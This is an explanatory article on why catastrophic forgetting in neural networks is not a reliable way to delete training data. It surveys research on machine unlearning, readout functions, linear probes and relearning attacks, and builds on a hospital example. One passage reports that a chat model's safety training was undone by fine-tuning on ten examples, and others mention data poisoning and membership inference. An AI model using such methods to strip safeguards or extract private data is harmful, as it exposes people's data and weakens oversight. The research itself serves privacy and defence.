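# Why catastrophic forgetting is not a substitute for machine unlearning

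## What are catastrophic forgetting and machine unlearning?

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's sharp loss of performance on earlier data or tasks after training on something else. Machine unlearning is a procedure that removes the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. Psychologists described catastrophic forgetting in the late 1980s, and most researchers studying it since then have tried to prevent it. Researchers named machine unlearning in 2015, and it grew into a field as privacy laws began to let people demand deletion of their data.

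An organisation that has to delete some data from a network can't do so just by training it on new material and waiting for the data to fade. Networks do lose old material this way, and they lose track of individual examples. Forgetting can also serve as one part of a deletion method that works.

Suppose a hospital has trained a neural network on the records of 50,000 patients to predict who will be readmitted within a month of discharge. One of them, a woman with a rare blood disorder, asks the hospital to delete her record. The hospital can easily delete the row from its database, but removing the record's influence from the network is harder because it helped set the network's weights.

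### How a network learns

Those numbers are the network's weights. A network is a long calculation that turns an input (a patient's age, diagnoses and test results) into an output (the risk of return), and the weights set how much each intermediate quantity counts. Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's predictions are from the true answers, and a gradient step then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The step changes w to w − η∇L(w), where w stands for all the weights, ∇L(w) is the gradient (the direction in which the loss L rises fastest) and η is a small step size. Training repeats this many thousands of times, each time on a small random batch of records. Fine-tuning is the same process, but it starts from already trained weights and usually uses different data.

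No single place in the finished network holds the woman's record. Her influence consists of many tiny adjustments, mixed in with everyone else's.

### Catastrophic forgetting

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reviews the first well-known demonstration, which McCloskey and Cohen published in 1989. They trained a small network on the 17 "ones" sums (1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9) until it answered all of them correctly, then trained it on the 17 "twos" sums. Its score on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials, to 1% by ten, and to zero by 15. Ratcliff found the same effect at about the same time in networks of several types and sizes.

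In an older experiment that McCloskey and Cohen used for comparison, Barnes and Underwood had volunteers learn pairs of nonsense syllables and adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learn new adjectives for the same syllables. The volunteers also forgot the old pairs, but more gradually.

Catastrophic forgetting happens because a network stores everything it has learned in one shared set of weights, which also lets it generalise to new inputs. When it trains on a second task, each step follows the gradient of the new loss alone. The old loss is low at the start, so most sizeable changes to the weights increase it, and later steps do not correct this because the old loss is not part of the training objective. Minimising the sum of the two losses would penalise steps that hurt the old task. French adds that the space of possible weights contains "weight cliffs", where even a small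 change wrecks earlier learning.

How much a network forgets depends on how far the old and new material overlap inside it. French argued that forgetting is largely a result of this overlap, and his remedy was to train networks to use fewer units for each pattern. McRae and Hetherington found that forgetting could disappear altogether if a domain has a lot of internal regularity and the network has first trained on a random sample from it. New examples then look much like the old ones, so training on them barely disturbs what the network has learned. The hospital's patients next year will resemble this year's, so training on their records may leave what the network learned from the woman's record largely intact.

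Early work also hinted that forgotten material could still be present in the network. McCloskey and Cohen had counted a sum as forgotten when the network's output strayed too far from the right answer. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured how long the network took to relearn the old items, and often found that a network that seemed to have lost everything could recover it very quickly. Later work showed that some forgetting is more thorough than this, but the result still matters here because it distinguished poor performance from absence of the information thirty years before that distinction became a legal question.

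Catastrophic forgetting affects modern deep networks as well as the small networks of the 1980s. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, write that deep networks "almost completely lack" the ability to learn continually, and a research field called continual learning exists largely to supply it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning*, also count unlearning as a beneficial kind of forgetting, in which developers deliberately make a model lose specified data. Their formula for harmful forgetting takes the network's performance on a task's test set at the end of all training, subtracts its performance on that test set just after it learned the task, and averages the differences over tasks. A test set normally consists of examples held back from training, so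 the score cannot be used to determine what happened to a single training record, such as one patient's.

### Machine unlearning

Cao and Yang coined the term "machine unlearning" in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015). They pointed out that when a user deletes a record, the system still has copies of it, statistics computed from it and models built on those statistics. To forget the record completely, the system has to reverse the record's effects on all of these. Cao and Yang judged unlearning by its completeness, which is how consistently the system's predictions match those of a system retrained from scratch without the record, and its timeliness, which is how much faster it is than retraining.

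Removing one patient's data is easy for some models. If the hospital's model consisted only of counts, such as how many patients with each diagnosis came back, you could subtract the patient from the counts and recompute the risks. The result would be identical to calculating them from scratch without her. Cao and Yang rewrote several learning algorithms so that they depended on the data only through sums of this kind. One of their test systems, a detector of malicious JavaScript, took over a day to retrain but less than a second to unlearn a sample.

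A deep network stores no such sums. *A Survey of Machine Unlearning* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2022) describes two obstacles to unlearning. Training uses randomly chosen batches, which makes the effect of any one example hard to trace, and each update depends on the ones before it. The woman's record therefore also affected later updates based on other patients' records.

For algorithms that learn step by step, Cao and Yang proposed removing the record's contribution and then resuming training on the remaining data from the model's existing state. They argued that this unlearns the record completely if the algorithm always converges to the same answer, or if training resumes from a state where a fresh run could have started. Deep networks meet neither condition in practice, because they can converge to many different answers and fresh training starts from random weights, which won't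 match those of a trained hospital model. Researchers still use a version of this method on deep networks, called retain-set fine-tuning, in which they continue training the existing model on only the remaining data and hope that it forgets the rest.

A deletion request specifies the training data that someone wants removed from the model. These data are called the forget set, and the remaining data are the retain set. The retrained model is the one the developer would get by training from scratch on the retain set alone, and researchers use it as the standard for judging unlearning. In the hospital's case, the forget set has one member and the retain set has 49,999.

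Training is random, so two runs on the same data give two different models, and comparing single models shows little. Exact unlearning therefore requires the unlearned model to have the same probability distribution as the retrained model. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) applies this requirement to the model's outputs on every possible input. *Machine Unlearning* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) applies it to the weights, which is stricter because models with different weights can give the same outputs. Retraining from scratch is exact by definition. SISA is also exact. It splits the data into separate parts, trains a small model on each and combines their predictions by vote, so a deletion requires retraining only one of them. Mercuri and colleagues report that SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 deletion requests on a dataset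 of purchases, but only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests on ImageNet, a large image collection.

Approximate unlearning requires only that the result be close to the retrained model. Some methods have a proven bound on the gap, usually expressed as (ε, δ)-unlearning, while others are supported only by test results. Mercuri and colleagues say that test results alone are not enough where privacy is at stake.

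None of these definitions requires the model to do badly on the forget set. If the remaining records contain many patients like the woman, a network trained without her data may predict her return quite well, and the unlearned network should too.

### Why people want data removed

The best-known motive for machine unlearning is legal. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have an organisation erase their personal data on several grounds, including withdrawn consent and unlawful processing. It is unclear how far this right extends to trained models. Nguyen and colleagues write in their abstract that regulations now require removal from models as well, but in their introduction they write that clearing the database satisfies the regulations. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has made companies destroy models built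 on improperly collected data.

Poisoned data are another reason for unlearning. In one attack that Cao and Yang describe, researchers sent a spam trap messages containing words from ordinary mail, and the filter that learned from the trap then classified 60% of legitimate emails as spam. An operator who finds such data has to remove their influence from the model before anyone can rely on it again.

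Medical models can also leak private information about patients. Cao and Yang cite work on a model that sets doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, from a patient's genes and background. An attacker with the model and some demographic details about a patient could infer the patient's genetic markers with up to 75% accuracy.

A membership inference attack tries only to determine whether a given example was in the training data. Such attacks often exploit the fact that models tend to be more confident on examples they were trained on. A successful attack on the hospital's model would reveal that the woman had been a patient there. Researchers also use these attacks to check whether unlearning has worked.

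Differential privacy addresses the risk during training. A differentially private training algorithm guarantees that adding or removing any one person's data changes the probability of any result by no more than a small, stated amount. Xu and colleagues note that it limits the contribution of every sample, whereas unlearning removes particular samples that a user has picked.

### What two surveys say about forgetting

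Mercuri et al. and Xu et al. both explicitly reject catastrophic forgetting as a form of unlearning. Mercuri et al. define it and say in one sentence that it is unsuitable because information on the original training set "can still be extracted" from the weights after fine-tuning. Xu et al. list it with differential privacy, data masking and online learning as techniques that people might confuse with unlearning, and reject it because the information "may still be accessible by analyzing the weights".

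This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because neither survey tested the claim experimentally. Mercuri and colleagues take it from *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019), which says only that the data "may" remain accessible, and Xu and colleagues cite a later paper for nearly the same sentence. Even that possibility is a serious problem for a procedure meant to assure removal. The hospital cannot honestly tell the woman that her record is gone if it cannot rule out that the record is still there. The surveys leave open how often data survive in the weights and whether a developer could arrange further training to prevent this.

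### Three requirements

Whether the woman's record can be recovered from the weights is only one consideration. A procedure for deleting it has to meet three requirements.

Machine unlearning has to target the chosen data. The hospital wants to remove one record's influence and keep that of the other 49,999, including those of patients with the same disorder who haven't asked for deletion. In catastrophic forgetting, nobody chooses what the network loses, which depends on how the new data happen to change its weights. A hospital that fine-tunes on a year with few child patients may end up with a network that is worse on children but as good as ever on the patient whose record it wanted to remove.

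Machine unlearning has to guarantee removal. If the network now gets the woman's risk wrong, the hospital has learned about only one output. She needs an assurance that nobody who examines the model can distinguish it from one the hospital trained without her data, or at least not beyond a stated margin.

Unlearning also has to handle repeated requests. Each removal starts from the model that the previous one left behind, so small errors can build up. Nguyen and colleagues warn that accuracy may also drop steeply as a model unlearns more data. Some requests will be adaptive, which means that people choose them after seeing models that the hospital published earlier. For example, a patient who finds out that the network rated her a high risk may ask for deletion for that reason. A guarantee that assumes requests are independent of the model's past behaviour might not cover her.

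## If a network fails on old data, has the data been removed?

A network that fails on old data may still have weights shaped by that data, because a wrong answer shows only what the network now outputs. Golatkar and colleagues illustrate this with a network that recognises handwritten digits. Suppose an operator tries to make it forget the digit 9 by removing the output score for 9. The network then labels every picture of a 9 as a digit from 0 to 8, so its accuracy on 9s is zero, but the layers that distinguish a 9 from a 4 have not changed.

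The hospital would learn just as little about its network's weights from a wrong prediction for the woman with the blood disorder.

### What someone could read from the weights

Golatkar and colleagues use the term "readout function" for any calculation on a model's weights that could reveal information about the forget set. One readout measures accuracy on the forget set. Others measure how confident the model is on those examples, or how fast it relearns them. An attacker who has the weights can try all of these and invent more.

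Their definition of forgetting compares readings from two groups of models. Let w be the trained weights, D all the training data, D_r the retain set, f the readout and S the procedure that is supposed to remove the forget set. The procedure works against f if

KL( P(f(S(w)) | D) ‖ P(f(S₀(w)) | D_r) ) = 0.

The first distribution describes the readings from models that were trained on all the data and then went through S. The second describes the readings from models trained on the retain set alone. These models may also go through a treatment S₀, such as added noise, as long as S₀ does not depend on the forget set. Otherwise S could do nothing, S₀ could retrain on all the data, and the two distributions would match with nothing removed. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. When it is zero,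 someone who sees a reading can't do better than chance at guessing whether the training data included the forget set.

This comparison counts only what the forget set adds. For example, Golatkar and colleagues note that if the forget set consists of face photographs, anyone can infer without looking at the model that the faces probably have two eyes.

The operator doesn't know which readout an attacker will choose. Golatkar and colleagues therefore prove that, for every f, the divergence between the readings is no larger than the divergence between the weights themselves:

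KL( P(f(S(w)) | D) ‖ P(f(S₀(w)) | D_r) ) ≤ KL( P(S(w) | D) ‖ P(S₀(w) | D_r) ).

A calculation can reduce or hide a difference between two groups of weights, but it can't create one. So if the weights have the same distribution in both groups, any readout computed from them does too, including readouts nobody has thought of yet.

Setting all the weights to a constant would satisfy the definition, because it brings the divergence to zero, but it would also ruin the model. Golatkar and colleagues therefore minimise the divergence together with the loss on the retain set. They acknowledge that the definition assumes the worst case, an attacker who knows the whole training procedure and could simulate every possible run. They suggest studying a narrower set of realistic readouts. Even that weaker standard would require the hospital to check more than accuracy.

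### The Streisand effect

Some unlearning methods deliberately make the network fail on the forget set, by raising the loss on those examples or by training the network on random labels for them. This can make the examples easier to spot. Golatkar and colleagues call this the Streisand effect, after Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous.

One experiment compared networks by how evenly they spread their probability over the possible labels. The original network was as confident on the forget set as on the rest of its training data, and a network retrained without the forget set was less confident. After the original network was trained with random labels, its uncertainty on the forget set clustered around the level of pure guessing, which matched neither its earlier behavior nor the retrained network's. An attacker could pick out the forgotten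 examples by this unusual uncertainty.

Too much confidence in a wrong answer can also distinguish a model from one that never saw the data. *LoTUS* (2025), a paper on an unlearning method of that name, discusses a model that classifies a picture of a cat as an airplane with increased confidence. Its accuracy on the forget set would look ideal, but a model that had never seen the picture would probably not behave that way.

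Membership inference scores can mislead in this way too. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) tested methods for removing one class from an image classifier. The original model had a membership inference score of 81.1% and a retrained model 26.3%, while two unlearning methods, Amnesiac and SSD, lowered the score to 4.2% and 4.9%. Researchers usually count a lower score as better, but a score far below the retrained model's also shows that the two models differ, and an attacker might be able to use that difference.

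### Being right without having seen the data

High accuracy on the forget set does not prove that a model remembers it. Golatkar and colleagues removed 100 images of one class from a collection of celebrity faces, and did the same with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Models retrained without those images still classified about 85% of the removed faces and 81% of the removed CIFAR-10 images correctly, because they had learned from other images of the same class. Pushing the error to 100% would have made the network worse on these images than if it had never seen them. Fine-tuning on the retain set left the network with no errors on them, which was better than the retrained models did.

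The accuracy gap between a retrained model and a fine-tuned one is easier to interpret when the task is harder. In *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, Tran and Woo (2026) removed a random 30% of the training images from TinyImageNet, which has many classes. A model retrained without those images classified 47.0% of them correctly, while the original model, fine-tuned on the remaining images, scored 60.9%. Since the retrained model reached 47% without seeing the removed images, only the other 14 points or so suggest a remaining trace.

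Even a close match on the forget set can be misleading. In the same experiment, SalUn, a method that changes only the weights most relevant to the forget set, reached 50.7% accuracy on that set, less than four points from the retrained model. But it had damaged the network in general, lowering accuracy on the retain set to 56.9%, compared with 93.0% for the retrained model.

When a whole class is removed, however, a model retrained without it never predicts that label, so its accuracy on the class is zero. Many studies remove whole classes for convenience, which may have encouraged the idea that accuracy on removed data should always be zero. That would be the wrong target for the hospital, which is removing one patient and keeping others like her.

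### Looking behind the final layer

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, looked for information that outputs might hide. They froze all the layers of an unlearned network except the last, trained a new final layer on the full dataset, and measured accuracy again. This test is called a linear probe. It shows whether the inner layers still separate the forgotten class from the others. Their results for removing one class from CIFAR-10 were:

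| Model | Accuracy on the removed class | Accuracy with a new final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Retrained | 0% | 77.4% |
| Retain-set fine-tuning | 47.7% | 89.7% |
| Random labels | 0% | 92.5% |

Retain-set fine-tuning is the closest of these to ordinary forgetting. It halved the network's accuracy on the removed class, but the probe's accuracy fell by only about four points. Random labeling reduced the network's accuracy on that class to zero, but the probe's accuracy changed even less. Gao and colleagues also applied several unlearning methods to the final layer alone, and most of them reduced accuracy on the removed class to zero or nearly zero. The inner layers of those models were unchanged, as in the example of the hidden 9.

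The retrained model scored 77.4% on the probe even though it had never seen the class, because features learned from other classes were useful for recognising it and the probe itself trained on examples of it. With one class removed from CIFAR-100, the retrained model's probe accuracy was 85.2%, higher than the original model's 75.0%. A high probe score alone is therefore not proof that data remain. The score has to be compared with the retrained model's, and on CIFAR-10 the random-label network was 15 points away.

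Yong and colleagues made this comparison more carefully by retraining ten models to measure how much such models differ by chance. They compared the models' internal representations (the values the network computes just before its final layer) on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. On the deleted class, pairs of retrained models averaged about 0.80. SSD reached 0.60 and Amnesiac 0.09, although both had zero accuracy on that class and kept over 97% on the rest. All seven unlearning methods tested fell outside the normal range for retrained models on this measure. The unlearned models therefore differ from retrained ones, but some of the difference could be damage from the unlearning itself rather than memory of the deleted class.

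### Spurious forgetting

Experiments on language models provide more direct evidence that forgotten facts can survive, because researchers can invent facts that a model could not have learned elsewhere. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 fictitious people and taught it to answer questions about them, such as where someone was born. They then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to around 10%, and later rose only to about 20%.

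To test whether the facts were gone, the researchers took copies of the model at many points in training. They trained each copy for one pass on questions about half of the original people, then tested it on the other half. This extra training did not include the people in the test, so the model could answer correctly only if their details were still in its weights. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps, and to 96% for the copy from the end of training.

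Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They argue that the new training disrupted task alignment, the model's ability to apply its knowledge to the task, but left most of the knowledge in place. They report a similar effect for safety training. A chat model's safety score fell from 100% to 0% after training on ten examples, and training on ten refusals brought it back to about 99%. This result is less conclusive because the refusals showed the model exactly the behaviour the score measures.

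A network can fail on old data that is still stored in its weights. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on two sets of fictitious people, A and B, and drew the answers for each set (hometowns, employers and so on) from separate lists. Then they trained it only on new people whose answers came from B's list. Recall of A collapsed, partly returned as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. The facts about A never reappeared in training, so the ones that returned must have been in the weights throughout.

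They reproduced this in a much simpler model, which stores each fact under a key

k = √α μ + √(1−α) e.

Here μ is a direction that all the keys share, e is specific to the fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. Training on new facts moves the internal state h of every old fact at a rate of approximately −α δ̄, where δ̄ is the average gradient of the new facts' losses with respect to their own internal states. This rate is the same for all the old facts, so their states shift together towards the new answers. The model stops giving the old answers, but the states hardly move relative to each other. The recovery comes from a normalisation layer, which keeps the internal states at a fixed size. A large common shift therefore shrinks the part specific to each fact. Getting the new facts right eventually requires a larger specific part, so training reduces the shift again.

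Subtracting the common shift from the small language model's outputs eliminated the collapse and left only the slow decline. Palit and colleagues then tested OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on real text. When they trained it on the manufacturers of real products, its recall of older facts fell and did not recover. But removing a single direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of those facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. An operator who waits to see whether deleted facts come back on their own could therefore miss facts that are still stored in the model.

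Some of the loss was permanent, because changes specific to each fact accumulated during training and weakened the network's memory of it. This fits the evidence that networks gradually forget individual examples. Palit and colleagues studied only one pretrained model, and they expect spontaneous recovery to be weaker on real data. Still, their results show that accuracy can fall through both temporary loss of access and permanent erosion, and the accuracy curve alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

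### Relearning as a measurement

In the 1980s, Hetherington and Seidenberg tested forgetting by timing how long a network takes to relearn what it lost. Their test is now a common way to check unlearning. Golatkar and colleagues used it on networks they had trained to get a forgotten class wrong. The networks' errors were similar to those of a model retrained without the class, but the networks relearned the class very quickly.

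Relearning time also has to be compared with that of a retrained model, since any network that has learned from similar data picks up new examples quickly. Yong and colleagues trained their classifiers on five images from the forgotten class and counted the epochs (passes through those images) until accuracy on new images of the class reached 90%. Seven of the ten retrained models reached 90%, in 44 to 48 epochs. Models unlearned with SSD took 25 to 35. Those unlearned with POUR-D, a method that works on the internal representations, took 15 or 16 in the two of three runs that reached 90%. The SSD and POUR-D models also kept much more of their accuracy on the other classes than the retrained models did, so greater losses on those classes don't explain their faster relearning.

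Other results from the same test are harder to interpret. A method called SCRUB recovered accuracy on the forgotten class in only 4 or 5 epochs, but by then its accuracy on all the other classes was zero. Amnesiac did not recover in any of three runs. Its internal representations were the second furthest from those of the retrained models, so slow relearning may reflect damage as well as removal.

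Tran and Woo turned relearning speed into a single score. They train the unlearned model on the forget set again and, at each step, record how far its error is above the level it would finally reach. The sum of these gaps is the relearning convergence delay, and a higher score means slower relearning. On TinyImageNet, retain-set fine-tuning and SCRUB had low scores and were therefore more vulnerable to relearning than Tran and Woo's own method. SalUn scored high despite its poor accuracy. One weakness of the score is that it includes the error at the start of relearning, so a model can score high partly because it performs poorly.

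The score may also depend on the training algorithm. Tran and Woo tried to remove nudity from an image generator, and used a different algorithm, Adam, for relearning. Adding noise to the weights during unlearning cut the nudity score from 0.413 to 0.224, but the generator also relearned nudity slightly faster, with the delay falling from 538 to 524.

A model sometimes recovers deleted material when it is trained on something else, which researchers call benign relearning. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, studied this with TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. They took a language model fine-tuned on the full set and used unlearning methods to remove ten authors, until the model no longer gave their full names. Then they compared further training on two kinds of harmless data: other questions about the same ten authors,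 such as where they were born, and questions that asked for different authors' names in wording close to that of the deleted questions.

Training on the similarly worded questions had the larger effect. On a scale where 1 means identical text, these questions scored 0.45 for similarity to the deleted ones, against 0.23 for the questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of one unlearning method, a few updates on the similarly worded questions restored some names, while training on the questions about the same authors restored none. The restored names did not appear in the training data for those updates, and a model is unlikely to guess the full name of an invented person, so the names had almost certainly stayed in the weights.

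Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning had mainly suppressed the standard phrasing of the answers ("The full name of the author is...") and had affected the names less. When they reworded the forget set in many ways before unlearning, the names no longer came back after 50 unlearning steps. The wording of a test matters for the same reason. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) compared six versions of a language model whose earlier training had been done in different orders. After unlearning, all six were less likely to produce the deleted text, so a test that used only the original wording would have passed them all, but only two were also less likely to produce paraphrases of it.

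The methods in these relearning studies mostly target the forget set directly. Catastrophic forgetting doesn't, so there is less reason to assume that it removes the data.

### Removing data and suppressing outputs

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) distinguish removal, the original aim of machine unlearning, from suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely through further training or a filter around the model. They write that most unlearning methods for generative AI are suppression, although people often discuss the two interchangeably.

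Suppression can't replace removal, because the information may remain in the weights and affect other outputs. Even a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to contain enough information to recognise him. Bogen and colleagues think suppression would probably not be enough if a law required a company to remove someone's data from a training set. It might be enough in other cases, depending on the law and how hard the information is to expose.

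Removal doesn't guarantee suppression either. A model retrained without a particular phone number could still produce it, because it has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. Bogen and colleagues also describe a person whose records a developer has fully removed by retraining. A user who gives the model public facts about that person, such as address and demographic details, might still get it to reveal the person's health status, because the model has learned from data about similar people.

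## Can ordinary further training be aimed at the data someone wants deleted?

Developers can't aim ordinary further training at the data someone wants deleted, because nothing in a training step depends on which data that is. What the network forgets depends on the training settings and on how the new data's gradients align with those of the old examples. Developers can target the data to be deleted, called the forget set, usually by including it in the training, but this tends to damage what the network learned from similar data that should be kept.

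### What one step does to an old example

Suppose the hospital takes one gradient step of size η on new data. The step changes the weights by −η∇L(new), where L(new) is the loss on the new data. For a small step, the loss on an old example z changes by roughly the dot product of z's own gradient with that change in the weights:

ΔL(z) ≈ −η ∇L(z) · ∇L(new).

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, the new data and the old example pull the weights in similar directions, so the step also lowers the loss on z. If it is negative, the step raises the loss on z and the network starts to forget z.

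Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, apply this formula to retain-set fine-tuning. A step on retained data raises the loss on the forget set only if the two gradients oppose each other. If they are aligned, the step improves the network on the data it should be forgetting. This could easily happen to the woman with the blood disorder, since training on patients who resemble her also teaches the network about her. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) applies the same formula to facts that a language model has already mastered, and concludes that the facts whose gradients most strongly oppose those of the new material are the most likely to be forgotten.

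The formula has terms for the old example, the new data and the step size, but none for whether someone asked for the example to be deleted. If two patients' records have the same gradient, a step changes the loss on both by the same amount, even if only one patient asked for deletion. The hospital could search for new data whose gradients oppose the gradient of the woman's record, but it would need her record to do so, and the gradients of the data it found might oppose those of many other records too.

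The approximation holds only for one small step. Over a long training run, the gradients change along with the weights, so the overlap at the start doesn't determine what the network will have forgotten by the end.

### A model with two weights

A very small model shows how badly further training can fail to target the data someone wants deleted. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained with squared error. The record to keep has input (1, 0) and label 3, and the record to delete has input (0, 1) and label 2. Training on both records from zero weights gives (3, 2), which fits them exactly. Retraining from zero on the retained record alone gives (3, 0), because nothing moves the second weight away from zero.

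The last three rows of this table start from (3, 2) and train until the model fits the data in question.

| Training | Weights | Prediction for the retained record (label 3) | Prediction for the record to delete (label 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | (3, 2) | 3 | 2 |
| Retrained model | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| Retain-set fine-tuning | (3, 2) | 3 | 2 |
| New data: (1, 0) with label 0 | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 |
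| New data: (0.6, 0.8) with label 0 | (0.96, −0.72) | 0.96 | −0.72 |

Fine-tuning on the retain set doesn't change the weights. The model already predicts 3 for the retained record, so the error and the gradient are both zero.

Training on the new record (1, 0) with label 0 pulls the first weight down to 0, which destroys the fact that was meant to be kept. It does not change the second weight, which holds the fact that was meant to be deleted.

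The new input (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with both old ones. The model predicts 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4 for it, and training moves the weights along the input until the prediction reaches the target of 0: (3, 2) − 3.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.96, −0.72). Both old predictions are now wrong. The prediction for the deleted record also exposes that record, since a retrained model would predict 0 and this one predicts −0.72.

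In this model, one step on a new input x′ changes the prediction for an old input x by −2η × (error on x′) × (x · x′). The damage therefore depends on how wrong the model is about the new data and how much the two inputs overlap. The formula for the loss gives zero for the first step, because the model fits the old records exactly and their gradients are zero. But that step moves the predictions slightly, which gives the old records nonzero gradients that oppose the new data's from the next step on.

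Training on (0, 1) with label 0 would have produced exactly the retrained weights, (3, 0), because (0, 1) is the input of the record to be deleted and 0 is what the retrained model predicts for it. With a real network, the developer has the input but doesn't know what a retrained model would predict.

### Fine-tuning on data the model already fits

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning*, proved that retain-set fine-tuning also fails in much larger linear models. They assume more weights than training examples and labels that follow an exact linear rule, so the model can fit everything perfectly. They then define three sets of weights:

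- The original weights are the smallest ones that fit all the data.
- The fine-tuned weights are the ones closest to the original that fit the fine-tuning data, which can be part of the retain set.
- The retrained weights are the smallest ones that fit the retain set.

The first theorem covers the case where the retain set and the forget set share no features, as in the two-weight example. The fine-tuned model then has zero loss on both sets. The retrained model also has zero loss on the retain set, but it predicts 0 for every record in the forget set, so its loss there is the average of the squared labels, which is 4 in the two-weight example.

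Ding and colleagues' second theorem lets the records share features. The retrained model can then apply some of what it learned to the forgotten records, which changes its loss on them. The fine-tuned model's loss on them is still zero, however many features overlap, because the original weights already fit the fine-tuning data and so are the closest weights that fit. In a simulation with 40 records, they fine-tuned on anything from 1 to 29 of the 30 retained records, and the loss on the other 10 stayed at zero in every case.

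Deep networks rarely fit their data this perfectly, but experiments on images give similar results. To make an image classifier forget one CIFAR-10 class, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned it on the other nine for ten epochs. Unlearning accuracy, the share of the forget set that the model gets wrong, was 100% for the retrained model and 8.36% for the fine-tuned one, which still recognised almost 92% of the images in the removed class. The fine-tuned model's accuracy on the retain set was 99.92%. Its membership inference score was 40.76%, compared with 100% for the retrained model.

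They also removed random images, which is closer to the hospital's situation. On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned model classified 99.8% of the removed images correctly, compared with 94.2% for the retrained model. On CIFAR-100, which is harder, the figures were 99.9% and about 75%.

If a network can't fit all its records and training has reached a minimum of the total loss, the records' gradients add up to zero, so the retain set's average gradient points exactly opposite to the forget set's. Fine-tuning on the retain set therefore starts in the right direction. But with one record to delete and 49,999 to keep, the retain set's average gradient is only 1/49,999 as large as the gradient of the record to be deleted. Fine-tuning would eventually reach the retrained model if the loss had a single minimum, but a deep network's loss has many, and fine-tuning may settle in one close to where it began.

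*Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) shows that using the forget set doesn't necessarily help either. When a model fits every training example exactly, the loss gradient is zero on both the forget set and the retain set. An update that follows these gradients to lower the retain set's loss, raise the forget set's loss, or do both therefore leaves the weights unchanged, except for any random noise the method adds. Some methods with proven guarantees rely on adding noise during fine-tuning. The theorem covers a single update from a perfect fit, so a real network would still move a little.

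Block and colleagues also point out that when many different models fit the retain set, low loss on that set can't define success, because the original model already has it. They define the goal as the simplest model that fits the retain set, for example the one with the smallest weights.

To test methods against this goal, they trained a small network on points from a sine curve plus some poisoned points, all with the value 1.5. They then tried to remove the poison and measured the largest remaining distance from the sine curve. These are medians over 20 trials:

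| Method | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descent on the retain set | 3.38 | 1.85 | 1.58 |
| Ascent on the forget set | 3.56 | 27.7 | 1,700 |
| MinNorm-OG | 1.89 | 1.07 | 0.84 |

Descent on the retain set made progress and then nearly stalled. Ascent on the forget set ruined the curve in places unrelated to the poison. MinNorm-OG, Block and colleagues' own method, did best, although the results varied a lot. After 1,000 epochs, the middle half of trials ranged from 0.64 to 1.24 for MinNorm-OG and from 1.04 to 2.43 for retain-set descent.

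MinNorm-OG alternates between training on the retain set and shrinking the weights in directions that hardly affect predictions on that set. In the two-weight model, the retained prediction depends only on the first weight, so the method shrinks the second to zero and produces (3, 0). The method never uses the forget set. It is aimed by an explicit preference for the smallest weights that still fit the retained data.

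Many developers already train with weight decay, which pulls all weights mildly towards zero and has a weaker effect of the same kind. If the loss includes a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights, each step multiplies the unneeded second weight by 1 − 2ηλ. With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.001, that weight would take about 35,000 steps to shrink by half.

### Why continual learning forgets anyway

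Ding and colleagues note that their result seems to contradict the research on catastrophic forgetting. In that research, the model trains on a new task that it gets wrong, so the gradients are large and the weights move. The model already fits the retained records, so training on them moves the weights less.

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, work this out for linear models that learn one task after another. If X holds the inputs of the new task and y its labels, training to convergence changes the weights from w to

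w + X⁺(y − Xw),

where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X, which converts errors in the predictions into the smallest change in the weights that corrects them. The part in brackets is the current model's error on the new task. If that error is zero, the weights don't move and the model forgets nothing.

A new task can cause forgetting without contradicting the old one. Evron and colleagues assume that a single set of weights fits every task, and forgetting still occurs. The earlier example used the rule (3, 2). A model that has seen only the input (1, 0) with label 3 has weights (3, 0). It then trains on (0.6, 0.8), whose correct label is 3.4. It predicts 1.8, so training adds 1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) and the weights become (3.96, 1.28). The model now predicts 3.96 for the old input instead of 3, because its weights didn't fit the new example and training changed them, even though the weights (3, 2) would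 have fitted both examples.

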